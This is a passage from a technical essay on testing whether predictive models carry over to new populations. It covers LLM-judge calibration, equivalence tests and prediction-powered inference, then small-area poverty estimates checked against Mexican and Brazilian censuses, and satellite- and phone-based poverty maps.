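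In a second experiment, systems wrote programs for 257 problems, and automatic tests labeled each program as passing or failing. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated each program's chance of passing. The researchers calibrated these estimates on GPT-4o's programs, 87.4% of which passed.

| System | Actual pass rate | Change from GPT-4o's standard setup | Mean residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert instructions | 87.2% | −0.2 points | Passed |
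| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 87.4% | 0 | Passed |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | Failed (−0.065) |
| Deliberately buggy system | 56.0% | −31.4 points | Failed (−0.280) |

The figures suggest that GPT-4o mini failed the test because the judge could hardly tell working code from broken code. This is a simpler explanation than Landesberg and Narayan's, which is that the model was judging its own work. GPT-4o mini's mean residual is the same size as the drop in its pass rate, so its programs got about the same average prediction as GPT-4o's. Any judge that weak would produce this result, and the paper reports elsewhere that judge verdicts on code were barely better than chance. The two systems that passed the test had almost the same pass rate as the source, so a judge that gave every program an 87.4% chance of working would have passed for them too.

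### Errors that cancel, and how many labels to collect

Suppose predictions are 0.10 too low for younger people and 0.10 too high for older people, and the target has equal numbers of each. The mean residual is zero, so the test will usually pass no matter how many labels the analyst collects. An analyst who cares about both groups has to test each one separately. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing subgroups or splitting the responses into ten bands by score.

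The number of labels required depends on the smallest shift worth detecting, $\delta$, and the standard deviation of the residuals, $\sigma$:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size $\delta$ (80% power). To detect a shift of 0.05 when the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the analyst needs about 283 labels. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many.

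The 283 labels are for one subgroup, so five subgroups require about 1,415. Testing more subgroups also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent subgroups and no real shift in any of them, the chance that at least one test rejects at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Dividing the significance level by ten brings that chance back to about 5% but raises the requirement to about 480 labels per subgroup.

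Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new system. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, 50 labels are enough to detect a shift of about 0.12 with 80% power, and 200 are enough for about 0.06. A test of this size would easily catch a system like the unhelpful one, but is less suitable for choosing between two good systems whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

### Showing that a shift is small

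With 50 labels, the test has only a 22% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, so an analyst who treats a pass as proof of transportability would miss such a shift nearly four times in five. The ordinary test also gives analysts an incentive to collect few labels, because a smaller sample is more likely to pass.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first states a tolerance, such as 0.05. The null hypothesis is that the shift is at least that large in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the analyst computes a 90% confidence interval for the mean residual and concludes that the shift is tolerable only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

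The table shows both tests when the mean residual is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Labels | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.06 to 0.08 | No shift detected | Can't rule out a shift of 0.05 |
| 400 | −0.015 to 0.035 | No shift detected | Shift is within tolerance |
| 10,000 | 0.005 to 0.015 | Shift detected | Shift is within tolerance |

With 50 labels, the interval is so wide that the model couldn't pass the equivalence test even if the mean residual were exactly zero. With 10,000, the ordinary test rejects because of a shift too small to matter. If there is no shift, an analyst needs about 309 labels for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. If the true shift is 0.02, this rises to about 619, because the shift is closer to the tolerance.

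The tolerance should come from the decision that depends on the model, and the analyst should set it before seeing the labels. In the age example, an organisation would use the model only if its error rate was below 20%. If the true rate is 15.5%, the organisation needs to label about 460 randomly chosen cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 20% with a one-sided test.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

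The mean residual can also correct the predictions. Suppose an analyst has $N$ unlabelled people from the target and a separate random sample of $n$ labelled ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the average outcome as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big).$$

The first term is the average prediction. The second is the mean residual, which estimates how far the average prediction is from the truth. If the model predicts 0.70 on average and its predictions for the labeled cases are 0.08 too high on average, the estimate is 0.62. The estimate is unbiased even for a bad model, as long as the analyst didn't fit the model to the same labels. To estimate accuracy instead of the average outcome, the analyst replaces the outcome with the loss and the prediction with a predicted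 loss.

The doubly robust estimate described earlier has the same structure, but it uses labels from the source, so it needs importance weights and conditional exchangeability. Neither is needed when the labels come from a random sample of the target.

The gain is in precision. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - f(X))}{n},$$

compared with $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$ for an average of the labels alone. When $N$ is large, the first term is tiny, and what matters is whether the residuals vary less than the outcomes. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for outcomes, 0.4 for predictions and 0.3 for residuals. With 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled people, the standard error is 0.030 instead of 0.050. The analyst would need about 270 labels to get the same precision without the predictions.

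If the residuals vary more than the outcomes, the predictions make the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the predictions by a coefficient estimated from the data. A coefficient of 1 gives the formula above, and a coefficient of 0 removes the predictions from the estimate.

Landesberg and Narayan use an estimate of this kind for average scores. With the unhelpful system excluded, 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true average. Intervals that used the correction and accounted for uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95% of the time.

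### Accuracy on particular kinds of task

A language model that solves 70% of mathematics problems may solve far fewer of the hard ones. Spreading 50 labels over five levels of difficulty leaves about ten per level, and an accuracy estimated from ten answers can easily be off by 15 points. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimate accuracy for each kind of task using several easily obtained measurements available for every question, including judge scores, comparisons with other models' answers, and the model's stated confidence.

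For tasks of kind $z$, their estimate, called LACE, is

$$\hat\theta(z) = \bar Y_L(z) - \hat\beta(z)^{\top}\big\{\bar S_L(z) - \bar S_T(z)\big\}.$$

Here $\bar Y_L(z)$ is the accuracy on labelled questions of that kind, and $\bar S_L(z)$ and $\bar S_T(z)$ are the average measurements on the labelled questions and on all questions of that kind, respectively. The coefficients $\hat\beta(z)$ describe how correctness varies with the measurements, and can differ between kinds of task. For ordered categories or continuous features such as text length, the averages also use data from similar questions.

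For example, suppose the model got 60% of the labelled hard problems right. The average judge score was 0.70 on those problems but 0.60 on all hard problems, so the labelled ones were probably easier than average. With a coefficient of 0.8, the estimate falls by 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, to 52%. The judge doesn't have to be calibrated, because the adjustment depends only on the difference between the two averages. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change the estimate.

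Zhang and colleagues tested the method with three language models on eight collections of 500 questions. They drew the labelled questions at random 100 times. The table shows the mean squared error from using labels alone divided by the mean squared error of each method, so a figure below 1 means that the method did worse than labels alone.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
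| Predictions fitted to the labels, with no correction | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference within five bands | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Prediction-powered inference with local averages | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| LACE | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Two versions of prediction-powered inference did worse than using the labels alone at every sample size. The version with local averages used the raw judge score at full weight, which adds noise if the score varies a lot but correlates poorly with correctness. LACE estimates the coefficients and shrinks them towards zero when the data are sparse.

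These gains apply to accuracy on the particular 500 questions in each collection. Someone deploying a model usually cares about new questions of the same kind, and for those the possible gain is smaller. The researchers' theory gives it as

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)R^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of questions with labels and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in correctness that the cheap measurements explain within one kind of task. With 200 of 500 questions labelled, $\pi$ = 0.4, and even perfect measurements would give a gain of only 2.5. The 500 questions are themselves a sample, and better measurements on them don't remove that source of uncertainty. The labelled questions also came from the same collection as the rest, so the experiment doesn't show how well the estimates would carry over to real users' requests.

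### Different people or a different relation

Once an analyst finds that a model does worse in one group, the remedy depends on the reason. The group may contain more people for whom the model does badly everywhere, which is a difference in case mix. Or the same covariates may go with different outcomes there. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, separate these explanations by reweighting the labelled population to match the group's covariates. Their statistic for group $a$ is

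$$T_a = E[L \mid A = a] - M_a,$$

where $A$ is group membership, $L$ is the loss, and $M_a$ is the average loss in the reweighted population.

In the age example, suppose a small district has the target's age mix and an observed error rate of 26%, while the national rate is 8%. Reweighting the national sample to the district's ages gives 15.5%, so the district's older population accounts for 7.5 points of the 18-point gap. Age doesn't explain the other 10.5 points, which are $T_a$. With 283 labels from the district, its error rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 10.5-point difference.

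Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their covariates belongs to the group. This probability can't exceed 1, which prevents the extreme weights that come from dividing by a small probability. The drawback is that the reweighted population includes the group itself. If half the people of each age in the national sample came from the district, $T_a$ would be only about 5 points.

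The analyst can also match on the outcome, which tests for label shift if the model doesn't use group membership as an input. Matching on the predicted risk tests whether the same prediction corresponds to the same outcome rate in each group. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues where the groups' covariates overlapped, matching on covariates removed the performance gap only under covariate shift, and matching on the outcome removed it only under label shift.

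A few labels can therefore answer questions that covariates alone cannot. In the blood marker example, 50% of flagged people in the target are ill under covariate shift and 32% under label shift. If label shift holds, testing about 60 flagged people would give an 80% chance of rejecting covariate shift.

The researchers also applied the method to racial and ethnic groups in census survey data from California. One model predicted whether a worker earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether a low-income person had public health insurance. Differences in covariates explained much more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, but improved the income predictions less. Both findings suggest that people with the same recorded covariates had different chances of having public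 insurance depending on their group.

A value of $T_a$ near zero doesn't show that the model is good. If the developers had too few older people in their training data, the model may do badly on older people everywhere. The method would then attribute a district's high error rate to its age mix, although a better model could reduce the error rate.

The result can also be uninformative if the covariates identify the group. Suppose the analyst matches on postcode. Only the district's own residents have its postcodes, so they receive all the weight. $M_a$ then equals the district's own error rate, and $T_a$ is zero however different the district is.

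## Small-area poverty estimates checked against censuses

Most censuses don't collect income data, so statistics offices have to estimate poverty for small towns. Researchers can test the estimation methods directly using the few censuses that do. They draw an artificial survey from the census, hide everyone else's income, estimate poverty in each town, and compare the estimates with the hidden figures. The tests described here all used data from Mexico or Brazil.

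Many checks of small-area poverty estimates against censuses concern a method from *Micro–Level Estimation of Poverty and Inequality* by Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw (2003), which economists usually call ELL. More than 60 countries have used it, often with World Bank support, according to *Evaluating alternative approaches to small area estimation of poverty*, a draft conference paper by Dang, Do and colleagues (2025).

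### From a survey to a map

ELL needs a household survey that records income and covariates, and a census that records the same covariates for every household. Both divide the country into clusters, which are villages or neighbourhoods of about 100 households. For household $h$ in cluster $c$, the model is

$$\ln y_{ch} = \beta^{\top}x_{ch} + \eta_c + \varepsilon_{ch}.$$

Here $y_{ch}$ is the household's income or spending per head, and $x_{ch}$ is its covariates, such as schooling and housing. The cluster error $\eta_c$ is whatever the cluster's households have in common that the covariates miss, such as a good road to market. The household error $\varepsilon_{ch}$ is particular to one household. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

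1. Fit the regression to the survey, which gives the coefficients $\beta$ and a residual for each household.
2. Average the residuals in each surveyed cluster to estimate its $\eta_c$. What remains of each residual is the household error, whose variance may depend on the covariates.
3. Draw a new set of coefficients from their sampling distribution, to allow for error in the survey.
4. Use these coefficients to predict log income for every household in the census. Add a cluster error drawn at random from those in step 2, the same for everyone in the cluster, and a separate household error for each household.
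5. Calculate the share of each town's people whose simulated income is below the poverty line.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The average result for a town is its estimated poverty rate, and the standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

The simulated errors are necessary because a poverty rate depends on the spread of incomes. Suppose the poverty line is 100 and the regression predicts an income of 120 for every household in a town. The predictions alone would imply that nobody there is poor. But if the errors in log income have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 36% of households are below the line.

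In a large town, the simulated errors mostly cancel out, so the method gives small standard errors. In Kenya's poverty map, the standard errors were about a quarter of the poverty rate for areas with 10,000 people and a tenth for areas with 100,000. At a poverty rate of 40%, those would be 10 and 4 percentage points.

### Differences that don't average out

Tarozzi and Deaton (2009), in *Using Census and Survey Data to Estimate Poverty and Inequality*, argue that such standard errors can be much too small. ELL requires households with the same covariates to have the same distribution of income in every town of the region:

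$$p(y \mid x, \text{town}) = p(y \mid x, \text{region}).$$

They call this area homogeneity. It is conditional exchangeability, with the region as the source and one town as the target.

There are many reasons to doubt area homogeneity. How much schooling raises income depends on local wages. A household without a television isn't necessarily poor if its village has no electricity. A regional survey can't show whether area homogeneity holds, because it estimates an average relation across the region and has few or no respondents in most towns.

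In the simplest violation, everyone in a town is somewhat richer or poorer than their covariates imply. This adds an area effect, $\alpha_a$, to the model:

$$\ln y_{ach} = \beta^{\top}x_{ach} + \alpha_a + \eta_{ac} + \varepsilon_{ach}.$$

If the town has $C$ clusters of $m$ households and the analyst knows the coefficients exactly, the error in the town's average log income has variance

$$\sigma_\alpha^2 + \frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{Cm}.$$

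The second and third terms shrink as the town gets bigger, but the first doesn't. ELL has no area term, so it treats the area effect as part of the cluster errors and assumes it averages out too. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.05 for area effects, 0.10 for cluster errors and 0.50 for household errors, with 100 households in each cluster.

| Households in the town | Standard error without an area term | Actual standard error |
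|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 15,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.050 |

A value of 0.01 here is about 1% of income. In the town of 15,000 households, the actual standard error is five times the stated one, although the area effect accounts for only 1% of the error variance. Tarozzi and Deaton get the same ratio for errors with similar correlations. They note that this ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem because it ignores uncertainty in the coefficients, which affects both columns.

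They also simulated a region of 25 areas with 15,000 households each, using surveys of 1,000 households. In an area with no area effect, ELL's 95% intervals contained the true poverty rate 98% of the time. In an area at the 75th percentile of area effects, the true rate was 21% and ELL's estimate averaged 25%. The intervals there allowed for an error of only two points, so they contained the true rate 8.5% of the time.

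Coverage can be poor even when location matters little. In another version, area and cluster effects together made up less than 2% of the error variance, but coverage at the 75th percentile was only 53%. Coverage can also be poor when the slope of the relation differs between areas. When a covariate's coefficient averaged 3 across the region but was 3.23 in one area, a simpler estimator than ELL had 56–63% coverage for that area's poverty rates.

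The ELL paper had already suggested a cautious alternative, which gives everyone in an area the same location error instead of drawing one for each cluster. In the first simulation, this raised coverage to 100% but widened the interval from 4 points to 42. Much of the extra width was unnecessary. ELL estimated each cluster error from only ten households, and the cautious version applied the large sampling noise in those estimates to the whole area. With the area effects actually used in the simulation, an interval of about 22 points, still five times the width of the standard one, would have been wide enough on average.

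### Tests on real populations

Tarozzi and Deaton then used the 2000 Mexican census to see whether real towns differ enough for this to matter. They took a 10.6% extract of the census, copied households to bring it up to full size, and studied the rural parts of three states. Their small areas were municipios, the local government units. They drew 250 artificial surveys per state, each with ten households from each of 50 municipios.

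They used a logistic regression instead of ELL to estimate each household's probability of being poor, then averaged the probabilities over each municipio. This method also depends on area homogeneity, and it had performed about as well as ELL in their simulations.

| State | Median poverty rate | Average width of 95% interval | Municipios with coverage below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiapas | 70% | 33 points | 33% |
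| Oaxaca | 69% | 41 points | 50% |
| Veracruz | 42% | 36 points | 48% |

In each state, coverage was below 50% in about a tenth of municipios, even though the intervals were too wide for many practical purposes. The earlier table for the same states comes from a later exercise, so its shares for poverty differ somewhat.

The test also put the method at a disadvantage. The census extract didn't identify clusters, so the researchers could use municipio averages as covariates but not village averages. Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw recommend using cluster averages to capture local conditions.

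*Brazil within Brazil* (Elbers, Lanjouw and Leite, 2008) reported better results for ELL in the state of Minas Gerais, where area homogeneity seemed unlikely to hold. The estimates were close to the true values and the confidence intervals appeared appropriate, but only after careful controls for community-level factors. Tarozzi objects that the covariates included local average income, which an analyst making a real poverty map would not have and which reveals much of what the model is meant to estimate. He also points out that the results come from only 41 artificial surveys, drawn under three sampling schemes.

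*How Good a Map?* (Demombynes, Elbers and colleagues, 2007) had earlier tested the method on a census of households in rural Mexican communities, and the results also supported it. ELL's original procedure gave standard errors that seemed appropriate, while some faster versions gave intervals that were slightly too narrow. Precision fell markedly when the income model did not capture differences between villages.

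However, Demombynes and colleagues made their small areas by grouping villages at random, and Tarozzi and Deaton argue that random grouping removes the problem under dispute. If village effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average effect in a random group of 100 villages has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Neighbouring villages may share a labour market or a drought, so their effects don't average out like this. When Tarozzi used the same census with actual states as the areas, coverage was better than with municipios but still below 95%.

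### Using the town's own respondents

ELL's estimate for a town makes little use of the incomes that the town's own residents report in the survey. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (Rao and Rao, 2026) explains that each simulation gives the town a random location effect and that these effects average out to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the covariates and the regional relation.

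Another method, empirical best prediction (EBP), estimates the area effect from the town's respondents. In a simple version without cluster errors, it multiplies their average residual by

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents in the town. With the standard deviations used above, $\gamma$ is 0.09 for ten respondents and 0.5 for 100. If 100 respondents have incomes 10% below their predictions on average, EBP lowers the town's estimated income by about 5%. With no respondents, $\gamma$ is zero and the prediction again depends only on covariates. EBP therefore helps least in the towns that most need a map.

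Rao and Rao also warn that ELL can greatly understate its error because it doesn't re-estimate the coefficients in each simulation. The warning applies to the simplified version they present, but the version Tarozzi and Deaton describe draws new coefficients each time, so its main weakness is the missing area effect.

Dang and colleagues compared the two methods on five census extracts from Mexico and Brazil. EBP was more accurate in Mexico, where area effects were larger. In Brazil the methods were about equally accurate, and ELL was slightly better with the 2010 data. This may help explain the earlier dispute, since ELL did well in the Brazilian test with real areas and poorly in the Mexican one. But the Brazilian test covered only one state, Minas Gerais, and the two tests used different covariates.

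### Household, village or town covariates

Analysts often have no recent census records for individual households. When they have only averages for each town, they can use these to predict the income of each household in the survey. Himelein, Corral and colleagues (2021) tested this approach and several others in *A Map of the Poor or a Poor Map?* They treated a Mexican survey of about 3.9 million households as a census and drew 500 samples from it, each designed like a typical household survey.

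Every method had a lower mean squared error than direct estimates, which use only a town's own respondents. But the methods that predicted household income from area-level covariates alone were considerably biased. Himelein and colleagues warn that an analyst can't know the size or direction of this bias in advance.

The bias can arise because town averages don't show how much households within a town differ. Suppose typical income in two towns is 28% above the poverty line, or 0.25 in logs. The standard deviation of log income is 0.3 in the first town and 0.7 in the second, so 20% of households are poor in the first and 36% in the second. A model with only town averages predicts the same income for every household in a town and assumes the same spread in every town. Using the average variance of the two towns, it would estimate 32% poverty in both. Adding household covariates can reduce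 this error, because predictions will then vary more in towns where schooling and housing vary more.

Dang and colleagues found that village averages can replace most of the household detail. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between estimated and true poverty rates, which is 1 if the estimates put the areas in the right order. In Mexico, the correlation for EBP was 0.956 with household covariates and 0.954 with only village and municipality averages; in Brazil, it was 0.969 and 0.965. In a simulated cash-transfer programme, leaving out the household covariates made the reduction in poverty about 0.01 percentage points smaller in Mexico and 0.13 smaller in Brazil.

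These results don't contradict the finding of bias. Unlike municipality averages, village averages contain information about differences within a municipality. Rank correlation would also not detect an error that raised every area's estimate by the same amount, so it is more useful to a ministry that wants to find the poorest areas than to one that wants to know how many poor people live in each.

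Models that used coarser covariates instead of household ones tended to be more robust to an out-of-date census and to random errors in the survey's covariates. But models with only municipality averages lost more accuracy when the survey was small or missed certain kinds of household. Village averages could partly correct for the missing households.

Some of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from how researchers used the survey weights. Mexico's population is very unevenly distributed across municipalities, so a few large municipalities dominate a model fitted with the raw weights, and their sampling errors affect the estimates for all the others. Rescaling the weights before fitting prevents this. Dang and colleagues found that ELL and models with only municipality averages were especially vulnerable. An analyst who compared methods using raw weights could therefore blame the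 covariates for an error that came partly from the weights.

### Applying the results in other countries

These tests take the differences between towns from real populations. In a simulation, the researcher has to choose the size of the area effects, and that choice largely determines how well ELL performs. With a census, the researcher can measure how often the intervals miss the true value in actual municipios.

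The tests are still easier than real poverty mapping in some ways. Because researchers usually draw the survey from the census itself, both sources record each covariate in the same way and in the same year. In practice, a survey and a census may define a household or an occupation differently, and they are often years apart. Dang and colleagues simulated some of these problems, but most other tests left them out.

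The census figures used as the hidden truth may also be inaccurate. In the rural areas that Tarozzi and Deaton studied, between 14% and 22% of households reported no income for the previous month. They compared median incomes with a separate survey and found no major discrepancies, but some households that the census counts as poor may have been paid at another time.

An analyst can't infer coverage in a Kenyan district from a coverage rate measured in Oaxaca, and Tarozzi and Deaton don't claim otherwise. Most countries that need ELL can't repeat the test, because their censuses don't record income. But an analyst there can estimate how large area effects typically are if the survey visits at least two clusters in many of the areas. If residuals in different clusters of the same area tend to be high or low together, the area effects are large and the intervals should be wider. The analyst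 can then estimate how wrong the estimates may be on average, but can't identify which unsurveyed towns are richer or poorer than predicted.

### Survey estimates as a benchmark

When researchers have no census data on income, they usually check machine-learning poverty maps against direct estimates from a survey. They report R², the share of the variation in the direct estimates that the map explains. But direct estimates for small areas are noisy, so R² can be a poor guide to the map's accuracy.

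Suppose true poverty rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across areas, and the direct estimates have a standard error of 10 points. The table compares three hypothetical maps, with R² calculated as a squared correlation.

| Map | R² with direct estimates | R² with true rates | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate exactly 15 points too low | 50% | 100% | 15 points |
| Random errors, correct on average | 40% | 80% | 5 points |
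| A copy of the direct estimates | 100% | 50% | 10 points |

The most accurate map has the lowest R² with the direct estimates. A flexible model can get a misleadingly high R² by learning the noise in the estimates used to fit it, as the map that copies them does. Testing the model on areas left out of the fitting prevents this, but R² would still be the same if every rate were 15 points too low.

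An analyst who knows the sampling variance can use squared differences instead. For the map that is 15 points too low, the mean squared difference from the direct estimates is 15² + 10² = 325. Subtracting the sampling variance of 100 leaves 225, and the square root of that is the correct typical error, 15 points. This works only if the map's errors are unrelated to the noise in the direct estimates, so the analyst can't use the same estimates to fit the map.

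In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) tested the usual way of validating poverty maps, which is to compare them with direct estimates. They treated Mexico's 2015 Intercensal Survey as a census, so that the true poverty rates were known, and drew 500 samples from it. They found that the usual comparison could mislead an analyst about which mapping method was best.

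The researchers also compared traditional methods with gradient boosting, a machine learning method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Their World Bank article, *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, describes three sets of covariates for the gradient boosting models: municipality averages from the census, publicly available geographic data, and the two combined.

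With suitable data, gradient boosting did about as well as traditional maps made from individual census records, in both bias and mean squared error. It requires only municipality-level figures, so it could be used in countries that won't release those records. The same algorithm performed poorly against the true poverty rates when it used only public geographic data, the version that Corral Rodas and colleagues consider closest to existing machine learning maps. When they simulated using this version to decide which places should receive aid, it did no better than traditional poverty maps.

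## Satellite and phone-data poverty maps checked within regions

Many recent poverty maps use no census. The analyst takes places where a survey has measured wealth and collects covariates for them from satellite images, mobile phone records or both. Images can show roads, buildings, crops and night-time lights. Phone records can show how often people call, how far they travel and what kind of handset they own. The analyst fits a model of how these covariates relate to wealth in the surveyed places, then uses it to predict wealth in unsurveyed places. The predictions rely on conditional exchangeability between the surveyed and unsurveyed places.

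The accuracy figures for these maps can be very high. In *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Lee and Braithwaite (2020) trained a model on 24 African countries at a time and predicted wealth in a 25th, explaining on average 86% of the variance in a survey-based wealth index. But that figure covers towns and villages together, so, as in the two-region example, it may come mostly from the difference between towns and villages. Night lights, for instance, can't rank villages with no detectable light, and about a fifth of the populated places in Senegal had none.

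### Telling towns from countryside

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested maps of ten countries separately for urban and rural areas. They described each place by 4,000 numerical features computed from satellite images, fitted a linear model to a random 75% of places, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for 100 random splits. They measured wealth by an index of household possessions in most countries, by income in the United States and by estimated consumption in India.

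They also simulated an aid programme that selects the fifth of places with the lowest predicted wealth and measured what share of the truly poorest fifth it found. The table gives the range across the ten countries.

| | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

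In every country, the rank correlation was at least 0.09 lower within at least one type of place, urban or rural, than across the whole country. Rural places were harder to rank in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban places were harder to rank in the other seven countries. Part of the drop occurs because wealth varies less among places of the same type, but the lower correlation still matters to an official who has to choose among villages.

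How much the headline accuracy depends on the contrast between town and countryside varies widely. The first two columns below come from figures in the study. The third, calculated from them, shows how much the map reduces squared error compared with assigning each place the average wealth of urban or rural places, depending on which it is.

| Country | Variance explained by the urban/rural label | Variance explained by the map | Reduction in the remaining error |
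|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 59% | 70% | 26% |
| Peru | 59% | 69% | 24% |
| Honduras | 58% | 66% | 20% |
| Indonesia | 52% | 58% | 13% |
| Kenya | 35% | 58% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 65% | 48% |
| Philippines | 28% | 47% | 26% |
| Mexico | 26% | 66% | 54% |
| India | 12% | 52% | 45% |
| United States | 8% | 49% | 45% |

In Indonesia, the urban/rural label alone explained 52% of the variance, and the satellite map explained 58%. In Mexico, the map explained 66%, much more than the label did. The two maps explain similar shares of the variance overall, but the Mexican one contains far more information about differences within urban and rural areas.

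Aiken and colleagues made a similar comparison using images alone. They trained a second model to predict the probability that a place was urban, and used that probability to rank places by wealth. In Honduras, the rank correlation between this probability and wealth was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the model trained on wealth. In Mexico, the figures were 0.57 and 0.83.

### Errors in who receives aid

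The maps made urban places look poorer than they were and rural places look richer. A model with limited information would be expected to do this, because it predicts something close to the average when the images don't distinguish a place clearly. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found the same pattern in East Africa, where models overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in wealthier, more urban ones. In their tests, methods that let the relation between covariates and welfare vary from place to place improved overall accuracy, but they barely helped in the areas where the models had done badly and didn't remove the bias in unsurveyed areas.

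Such errors change who gets aid only if they change how places are ranked. That happens when the model pulls some predictions towards the average more than others.

The simulated national programmes gave rural areas too little aid in eight countries, by one to five percentage points. In Peru, 97% of the places selected should have been rural, but only 92% were. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received two to three points too much. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the maps there missed poor urban neighbourhoods because the models associate built-up land with wealth. Random noise of the same overall size would have produced the opposite error in these two countries, so the bias must come from something specific to the satellite predictions.

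The researchers attribute this to urban places being only slightly richer than rural ones on average. But the link between wealth and urbanisation is about as weak in India as in the United States, and the Indian programme gave rural areas slightly too little. Across the 100 random splits within each country, the size of the allocation error was also only weakly related to their measure of how far the map relied on urbanisation, except in the United States.

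They tried two corrections. One shifts the urban and rural predictions so that each group has the right average. This often improved the division of aid, but it always moves aid towards rural areas, so it can worsen the division where the map already misses the urban poor. The other uses the survey to set separate quotas for urban and rural places. With the true urban/rural labels, the quotas gave each group close to its proper share. Neither correction helped in most countries when the labels were predicted from images.

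Officials also can't work out from a quota which places to choose. A programme could send the right share of its aid to rural areas and still pick many of the wrong villages.

### Holding out whole districts

Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets can make a map look more accurate than it would be in a new area. Neighbouring villages often have similar soil, roads and wealth, and may share a phone tower. If one village is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, the model can do well on the neighbour because it has already learned what the area looks like. Holding out whole administrative divisions prevents most of this.

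Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, measured the difference in Sri Lanka. They mapped 13,985 local divisions, the smallest administrative units, using phone records from two operators and satellite data, all from 2013. The reference was an index of assets and housing from the 2012 census. Their main model was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. They measured recall, the share of the poorest quarter of divisions, according to the census index, that the model also placed in its poorest quarter.

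| What the researchers held out | Recall for the poorest quarter |
|---|---|
| Random local divisions | 87% |
| Whole secretariat divisions, with about 42 local divisions each | 83% |
| One whole province at a time | 46% to 94% |

Random selection would have a recall of 25%, and ranking divisions by how dark they are at night had 45%. So the model was still useful when whole secretariat divisions were held out, and it lost only four points. But a held-out secretariat division usually has neighbours in the training data. When the researchers held out a whole province, recall was 94% in Western Province and only 46% in Northern Province, which had been through a civil war. The province results aren't directly comparable with the other two rows because they concern the poorest quarter within each province, so a model can't score well on them just by separating poorer provinces from richer ones.

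The right test depends on where the map will be used. Aiken and colleagues chose random splits because such maps often fill in the gaps between surveyed places. That is reasonable if the survey visited every district. If fighting kept surveyors out of a province, the analyst needs to know how accurate the model is in provinces missing from its training data, and should expect that accuracy to vary a lot from province to province.

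Even the stricter tests in Sri Lanka may overstate how well the models predict. Some covariates came from a neural network trained on the satellite images, and Algama and colleagues could not determine whether its training had excluded the labels of the held-out divisions.

The model found 86% of the 25 poorest secretariat divisions, but only 55% of the 100 poorest local divisions. The two lists aren't equally hard to match, so this gap isn't clear evidence that the map ranks large areas better than small ones. Each test held out about 66 secretariat divisions and 2,800 local ones. If the researchers drew the lists from those, choosing at random would find 38% of the secretariat divisions on the first list and under 4% of the local divisions on the second, which would make 55% the more impressive result compared with chance. Even so, a programme that used the map to choose 100 local divisions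 to fund would miss 45 of the 100 poorest.

The model was also much better at ranking rural divisions (a rank correlation of 0.76) than urban ones (0.52). All the divisions labelled as poor in the training data were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from.

All these figures measure agreement with the asset index, which isn't the same as poverty. When the researchers compared the index with official estimates of consumption poverty, only 17 secretariat divisions were among the 25 poorest by both measures. The official estimates also contain errors, but a map that reproduced the asset index perfectly would still have missed eight of the 25 divisions that the official estimates ranked poorest.

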